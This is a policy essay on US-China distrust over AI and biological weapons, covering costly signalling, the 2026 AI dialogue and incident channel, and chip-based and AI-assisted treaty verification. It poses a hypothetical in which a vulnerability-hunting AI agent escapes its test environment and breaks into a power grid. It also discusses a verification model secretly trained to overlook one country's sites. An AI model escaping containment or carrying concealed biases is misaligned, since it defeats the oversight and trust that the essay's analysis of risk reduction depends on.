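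When officials connect AI and biological weapons, they often do so because AI makes weapons easier to build. For example, *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026), a news report from August, describes White House efforts to restore expertise lost in staff cuts, as officials increasingly feared that AI could make deadly pathogens easier to create. This is technical spillover, and it could justify stronger defences against every possible attacker without changing anyone's opinion of China. Unofficial experts from both countries took a similar view in February, when NTI and CACDA (2026), an American and a Chinese arms control organisation, called for joint assessments of the risks where AI meets biology.

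Suspicion aimed specifically at China has been easier to see in trade. In July, Li (2026) reported in *Record Chinese biotech out-licensing meets rising US scrutiny* that a surge of deals between Chinese drug developers and foreign companies was running into American security fears. In October, Representative Sheri Biggs introduced three bills on Chinese dual-use technology in American defence systems, with biotechnology among their subjects, according to Bergeson (2026) in *House Bills Targeting Chinese Technology in U.S. Defense Systems Would Address Biotechnology*. A week later, the state newspaper China Daily ran a commentary titled *Washington weaponizing blacklist by targeting biotech* (2026).

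These disputes resemble the ones over AI. The US government put subsidiaries of BGI on the Entity List in 2023, partly because it feared that their genetic data would reach the Chinese military. It had given much the same reason for restricting chip exports. The resemblance does not show that one suspicion caused the other, and Kot's account of American export controls suggests a common cause. Xi Jinping's policy of bringing civilian institutions into national security would make Chinese companies look suspect in both fields.

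Washington has also proposed AI as a remedy for biological suspicion. In September 2025 President Trump promised the United Nations an AI system for verifying the BWC "that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, called the pledge unexpected but potentially useful. The arms control blog The Trench was sceptical because no working paper or official explanation had followed by the time treaty members met that December. SIPRI (2026), a Swedish peace research institute, noted in March that nobody had yet used AI even for the treaty's routine reporting. If Washington builds such a system, distrust over AI could spread directly to biology, because Beijing would have to let an American model assess its laboratories.

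### The case against a biological arms race

Cross and Carus think the argument overstates the role of technology. By their count, only about two dozen countries have had organised biological weapons programmes since the start of the twentieth century. Seven had one between the world wars, and the number of simultaneous programmes peaked at ten in the late 1970s. In 2025 the American government accused only Russia and North Korea of having offensive programmes. Adding Iran and China, about which it had lesser concerns, would bring the total to four. That is still low by historical standards, even though biology has advanced enormously since the 1970s.

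Most of these programmes also had fewer than 100 staff, did not last long and never produced an effective weapon. Only the United States and the Soviet Union are known to have been able to spread disease over large areas. Japan's attacks on China in the Second World War remain the only large-scale use of biological weapons. Cross and Carus infer that even the countries that explored these weapons found little military value in them. A commander cannot be sure where a contagious disease will spread, and Covid-19 probably made leaders even warier of using one.

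They consider this lack of usefulness more important than the moral taboo. Governments readily give up weapons they don't want, particularly when it wins them diplomatic credit. France, Britain and the United States all abandoned biological weapons and relied on nuclear ones.

When countries did start biological weapons programmes, the push often came from inside. Influential scientists in Canada, Britain, the United States, Japan, Rhodesia and South Africa promoted the idea, usually with only a vague notion of how an army would use the weapons. Some programmes already existed before anyone looked for a military purpose for them. During the Second World War, American officials had poorly sourced reports of German biological weapons, which Cross and Carus think served to justify a programme that its supporters already wanted.

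Governments have overestimated some foreign biological weapons programmes and underestimated others. The Allies exaggerated Germany's programme and largely missed Japan's, and the United States later underestimated the Soviet one. In an arms race, each side needs some idea of what the other has. Governments can count battleships and missiles, but countries rarely keep large stocks of biological weapons, so outsiders have no good measure of who is ahead. Biological weapons also bring no prestige, because their owners have to hide them.

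Cross and Carus also cite recent history as evidence that suspicion alone is not enough to start an arms race. For about a decade, Russia has accused the United States and its partners of running secret biological weapons programmes, yet they know of no country that has responded by starting its own. They expect any future use of biological weapons to consist mostly of assassinations, sabotage and other small, deniable attacks.

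This is a strong case against treating an arms race as the natural result of better technology. Its weakest part is the count of programmes, because Cross and Carus argue that intelligence agencies usually cannot detect small secret programmes but also use the small number detected as evidence that few exist. The peak of ten in the late 1970s draws on decades of evidence from defectors, trials and opened archives, which the 2025 figure lacks. If agencies currently notice half of all programmes and raise no false alarms, four suspects would imply about eight real programmes, not far below the peak. The absence of any known response to Russia's accusations is weak evidence for a similar reason, since a government that did respond would keep quiet about it.

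Their own historical account also gives fear a larger role than their conclusion does. They accept that the Allies organised biological weapons programmes in the Second World War to be able to retaliate against Germany, whose programme turned out to be far less advanced than the Allies had feared. That is close to a security dilemma, although it arose in wartime against a country that really was expansionist. A count of all the world's programmes also cannot rule out a race between two particular countries.

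### Where better AI could weaken that case

The most important part of the argument is military usefulness, which AI might change. If AI made the effects of a biological weapon easier to predict and limit, one of the main reasons for armies to reject such weapons would weaken. Some Chinese officers have been interested in this possibility since long before modern AI. In 2005 Guo Jiwei, a military doctor, imagined biological weapons that would disable an enemy precisely and reversibly. But no commander could rely on a computer's prediction without tests, which would be slow and hard to hide.

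AI could also let a smaller group do the work. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people, some of whom eventually talked. A programme that needed far fewer would have fewer potential defectors and less construction for satellites to photograph. This would give more grounds for Cross and Carus's doubts about intelligence and make their low count of programmes less reassuring.

AI may also help analysts by searching scientific papers and purchasing records for odd patterns, but this could easily add to suspicion. Suppose one laboratory in 1,000 does secret weapons work, and an AI tool catches 90 per cent of guilty laboratories but wrongly flags 5 per cent of innocent ones. Among 1,000 laboratories, it would probably flag the guilty one, along with about 50 innocent ones. An official who saw only the list might conclude that the rival had a vast hidden programme.

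Other parts of the case would hold even if AI became much better. A secret weapon would still be useless as a deterrent, and nuclear powers would still have a more dependable deterrent. The bureaucratic causes would also remain, and AI might strengthen them. Yuri Ovchinnikov reportedly won support for Soviet biology by presenting it as vital to national defence. An ambitious scientist in Washington or Beijing could now say the same about AI and biology, and officials who already feared the rival's AI would be receptive.

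## Signals of restraint and whether they can be believed

A rival could weaken the case for a new weapon by giving the officials who would fund it a reason to be less afraid. Promises won't reassure them if a hostile government would make the same ones. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the American political scientist Andrew Kydd worked out what kind of gesture might reassure them.

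### What makes a gesture believable

Kydd defines trust as the belief that the other side would rather cooperate than exploit one's own cooperation. A costly signal is a gesture that a trustworthy state is willing to make and an untrustworthy one is not, because the untrustworthy state would lose more by making it. A security seeker that pulls its troops out of a neighbouring country loses some protection, while an expansionist state that does the same also loses the conquest it was hoping for.

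Suppose either kind of state gains 5 points if its rival believes it only wants security, since a security seeker then faces a calmer rival and an expansionist faces a less careful one. An expansionist would lose 7 points in missed opportunities by scrapping some of its bombers. A security seeker that scrapped them would lose 10 points if its rival turned out to be expansionist and nothing otherwise, so if it puts the chance of that at 30 per cent, its expected loss is 3 points. The security seeker will scrap the bombers and the expansionist won't, so a rival that sees them scrapped can relax.

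A more frightened security seeker, which puts the chance at 60 per cent, would lose 6 on average by scrapping the bombers, so it keeps them. Scrapping half as many would cut its average loss to 3, but an expansionist would lose only 3.5 by doing the same and would accept that to be believed. Being believed is worth 5, and only a gesture between about 71 and 83 per cent of the original size makes the expansionist lose more than that while the security seeker loses less. If the security seeker puts the chance at 80 per cent, no size works.

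Kydd is more hopeful than this example suggests, arguing that even states that deeply mistrust each other can reassure each other if both are in fact trustworthy. But the example shows why a rival's failure to make a large gesture is poor evidence of hostility, since the rival may just be afraid.

Kydd's main example of successful reassurance is Mikhail Gorbachev. Between 1987 and 1989 he withdrew Soviet forces from Afghanistan, announced a cut of half a million troops, let the communist governments of eastern Europe fall, and signed a treaty under which the Soviet Union destroyed about twice as many missiles as the United States. An expansionist Soviet leader would probably not have let those governments fall.

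The test also assumes that both sides agree on what a state gives up when it makes a gesture. Nixon made a real sacrifice when he renounced biological weapons, but many Soviet officials believed he had only moved the work elsewhere.

### The nuclear statement of 2024

In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the autumn 2026 talks, called this the only concrete understanding on AI the two governments had reached.

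By Kydd's test, the statement is almost worthless as evidence of intent, because an expansionist leader wants to prevent software from starting a nuclear war as much as a security-seeking one does. If 90 per cent of expansionist states and 95 per cent of security-seeking states would make this promise, an analyst who thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the rival is expansionist should lower that estimate only to 29 per cent. The promise required no change from the United States, which had already adopted the same rule in its 2022 nuclear policy. Neither country can inspect the other's command system to check that it is keeping the promise. The statement also does not specify how far humans may rely on AI to detect incoming missiles.

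The promise may still be reliable, because each president is safer with the decision in human hands whatever the other does. Governments don't need a costly signal to believe that a rival will act in its own interest. The statement also gives officers in both countries something to cite when they argue against a colleague who wants to automate the decision.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

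Official talks on AI began in Geneva in May 2024. According to Brookings, the United States sent technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China treated the talks as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had earlier talks on climate change, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. The talks did not continue after the change of American president, which Asia Society attributes mainly to how Washington had staffed them.

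Trump and Xi agreed to try again at an intergovernmental dialogue on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026 (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). This time the officials who ran the trade negotiations took charge. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. China's commerce ministry counted this meeting as the first AI dialogue (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

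After Xi's state visit to Washington later that week, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which would next meet by November, and a channel for incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the title does not limit the talks to machines that far surpass people. The White House said both governments had agreed to use the term. The Chinese announcement, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), confirmed the dialogue and the channel but still called the technology AI.

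The announcements left out most of what would make a channel work, including a definition of an incident. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A Chinese commentary, 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, cited people close to the Chinese negotiators on what the November round should settle, including what counts as a major risk, which incidents a government must report, how quickly and in what detail, and what happens if it fails to report one.

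It is doubtful whether that round took place in November. Bessent said on 10 November that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But five days after that meeting, the law professor Abiri still described the round as due that month, and neither government seems to have announced one since. The dialogue's only known meeting was in September, as part of a trade negotiation, and it is known to have produced only an agreement in principle to set up the channel.

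Neither government gave up anything to get this far, so an expansionist government could have agreed as easily as a frightened one. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the September talks left out chip export controls, the American policy that matters most to Beijing. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, warning that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

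Using the channel would be harder than agreeing to it, because a government that reports the escape of one of its models admits an embarrassing failure and gives its rival a clue to what the model can do. The first honest report of this kind would therefore be better evidence of good faith than anything the two governments signed in 2026.

### What happened in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. According to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026), Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

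The next day, Bessent announced a more specific result, telling the broadcaster CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. This would go further than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither a military pledge nor the dialogue. It reports Xi as saying that the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. The omission makes the pledge harder to believe, because a government faces few consequences for breaking a promise that it has not publicly repeated.

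Even if Xi did agree, the pledge is vague. An officer who takes three seconds to approve a machine's list of targets would count as "involved", and neither government has defined a "major" operation.

Three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. In a video call on 6 November, Chinese officials had already expressed "serious concern" about recent American restrictions, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026). Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed the new chip rules among the tests of the improvement in relations.

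Bessent said that competition would not affect the military pledge. A Chinese analyst who applied Kydd's test would still give more weight to the chip rules than to the pledge, because the rules reduce American companies' sales, while the pledge requires no sacrifice. The rules are good evidence that Washington badly wants to stay ahead, but they don't show why, since any of the three diagnoses of the rivalry could explain it.

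Xi's appeal for cooperation was equally weak evidence of restraint, since if China were behind, it would make such an appeal whatever its aims. Beijing also says that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) repeated this position two days after the dialogue was announced. Since Washington rejects global governance outright, China can support it without much risk of being bound by it.

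### When an accident looks like an attack

Suppose a Chinese company is training an agent to find software flaws, and the agent escapes from its test environment onto the internet. It keeps looking for flaws, and within an hour it has entered the control system of an American power company. The Americans see traffic from China and a skilled intrusion into the kind of target that the Volt Typhoon hackers chose. They have no evidence that Beijing ordered it, but they wouldn't expect to find any even if it had.

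The company in China may not have noticed the problem, or may be hoping to fix it before it has to tell the government. If Washington retaliates against Chinese networks, officials in Beijing will know only that they gave no order and that the Americans have attacked them. Each government will then have what looks like proof of the other's hostility, even though neither has done anything it considers aggressive.

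How much a message could help depends on when it arrives. Suppose American officials think there is a 75 per cent chance that the intrusion is deliberate. If Beijing calls afterwards to say it was an accident, their estimate should hardly change, because an attacker would say so too. A call that comes before the Americans have found the intrusion is much more persuasive, since an attacker would lose the advantage of surprise by making it. If 5 per cent of attackers and 50 per cent of governments with a runaway agent would give such a warning, the probability of an attack drops to 23 per cent. If Beijing also explains how to shut the agent out, the Americans can test the explanation by trying it.

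So speed matters a great deal. A channel between two capitals does little if the company hides the escape from its own government, which then can't report it, or if criminals are running a downloaded model that no developer can recall. The channel also works only if the other government answers. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

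A signal of restraint must also reach the people who monitor for attacks. In January 1995 Norway launched a research rocket after notifying Russia, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews. They reported a possible missile, and President Yeltsin's aides opened the briefcase he would have used to order a nuclear strike.

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. At the September summit, the governments also promised faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), and this may help. Routine reports of small incidents would give officials practice. According to the Chinese commentary on the November agenda, without reports nobody can build up a record of cases and learn how the risks are changing.

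A channel does nothing to prevent accidents, so Abiri thinks the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, which would be useful but would not require anyone to run the tests.

### Checking limits on AI

A government can check a limit on equipment more easily than a limit on behaviour. Training the largest models takes thousands of chips running for weeks or months, so most verification proposals start with the chips.

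Yonadav Shavit set out one such scheme in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a record of the model weights in its memory, and the developer would keep a log of how it had trained its models. Inspectors would later check a random sample of chips to see whether the saved weights matched the log, if necessary by repeating a small part of the training. A developer that had secretly trained a larger model would have chips with records it could not explain.

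Inspectors would need to examine only a small share of a country's chips. If a country had a million and used 5,000 of them for a forbidden project, a random sample of 600 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of those. But this works only if the inspectors know about every chip. Export controls make that harder, because a Chinese company that has obtained banned chips has a strong reason to leave them off a register. China also makes its own chips, which may not keep the records the scheme needs.

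Limits on use are much harder to verify. An inspector could watch a drone wait for human approval before it fires, and a software update could remove that step the same evening. The pledge Bessent described is a limit on use. A limit on training would be easier to check, but Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development, arguing that a slowdown would help China catch up (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*).

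Accepting inspectors would itself be a costly signal. China would have to reveal how many chips it has and how it got them, and the United States would have to open private companies to inspection, though their methods are worth billions of dollars. A government planning a secret dash for superintelligence would have much more to lose from inspections than one that was not.

### An AI system to verify the biological weapons treaty

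In September 2025, Trump promised an AI system to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), but by that December Washington had still not explained how the system would work. Making the promise required no spending, and a proposal like this is little evidence of restraint until somebody funds it.

AI could help verify each country's yearly declarations by comparing them with its scientific papers, equipment purchases and satellite images, and flagging any laboratory that publishes on a dangerous organism but appears in no declaration. It might find gaps such as the marine toxin research that worries the State Department, but it could not establish what the research was for.

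Beijing would also have to trust the model. An American company could train a system to overlook American sites, and a user might never find out. Publishing the weights would help, since each government could run its own copy on the same documents and compare the answers, but nobody can yet read a model's weights well enough to rule out a hidden flaw. Alternatively, each government could build its own system, and they could investigate only the sites that both systems flagged. This would protect each from the other's false accusations, but either could keep its own sites from being investigated by building a system that never flags them.

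The more convincing step would be for Washington to offer to let foreign inspectors into its secret biodefence laboratories, with or without AI. It rejected compulsory visits in 2001, partly to protect secret projects, so the offer would risk something it has shown that it values.

### Can trust spread as suspicion does?

Some experts hope the two governments can begin with a danger neither wants, such as a terrorist group using AI to make a disease. The joint risk assessments that NTI and CACDA proposed could be one way to start. The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a code of conduct for scientists, are a precedent. Tianjin University and Johns Hopkins University helped draft them, and an international network of science academies endorsed them in 2021.

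Screening orders for synthetic DNA is a more practical example. Companies make DNA from sequences that customers send them, and many first compare each sequence with those of dangerous organisms. If Chinese suppliers screen and American ones don't, a terrorist can order from America, so each country is safer when the other screens well. In a 2025 study in the journal *Science*, researchers led by Microsoft used AI to redesign dangerous proteins so that screening software often missed them, then worked with suppliers to update the software so that it caught most of them. Giving Chinese suppliers the same fix would protect Americans too.

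Cooperation to keep diseases away from terrorists is easy to agree on because it suits both governments whatever their wider aims. For the same reason, it is little evidence of what those aims are. An expansionist China would want such cooperation just as much as a peaceful one would. If both are equally likely to join a screening scheme, joining should not change anyone's opinion of China's aims.

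The Soviet Union helped to eradicate smallpox while its weapons programme worked on the virus. Gorbachev's costly signals were good evidence that he would not invade western Europe, but a year or two later he was telling Western leaders that the biological weapons programme did not exist. A government that had taken those signals as evidence about Soviet laboratories would have been wrong. Mercer's account of reputation also implies that suspicion will usually spread further than trust.

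Joint work could still reduce suspicion by producing direct evidence. Scientists who visit a laboratory regularly learn who works there and what equipment it has, and they may notice if it closes a corridor or moves its best people. But they would learn only about that laboratory, and a secret programme would probably be in another.

### Do talks serve the side that is behind?

Sceptics such as Dodge and Hochberg think China favours limits on AI partly because it is behind. Even a discussion of testing methods might show Chinese engineers which abilities American developers worry about, and so which are worth pursuing.

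The objection is strong against a limit on training that nobody can check, but weaker against measures that do not affect the pace of development. The four measures under discussion differ greatly in how much they expose a government to cheating.

| Measure | What a government loses if the other side cheats |
|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders at home | Nothing, since it is still safer than without screening |
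| An incident channel | Time, if it acts on a false message |
| Exchanging ways to test models | Some knowledge of what its own models can do |
| A limit on training | Possibly its lead |

Acting on a warning from the other side takes almost no trust. The government that receives it can check it against its own networks before deciding what to believe, and is no worse off for having received it. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) takes this approach and argues that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition.

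A government can also use talks as leverage. Beijing suspended the nuclear talks in 2024 over Taiwan, and it could suspend the AI dialogue over chips. Washington might then have to choose between its export controls and a channel it had come to rely on. Keeping chips out of the September talks reduced that risk, but it also excluded the subject on which the United States could have signaled restraint most convincingly.

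Not every agreement would favour the side that is behind. Brookings lists open models among the issues the two governments still have to address. A rule against publishing the weights of dangerous models would mainly restrict Chinese companies. If Beijing accepted one, it would give up customers and influence abroad, and American officials would have better evidence of restraint than any Chinese statement on AI has provided so far.
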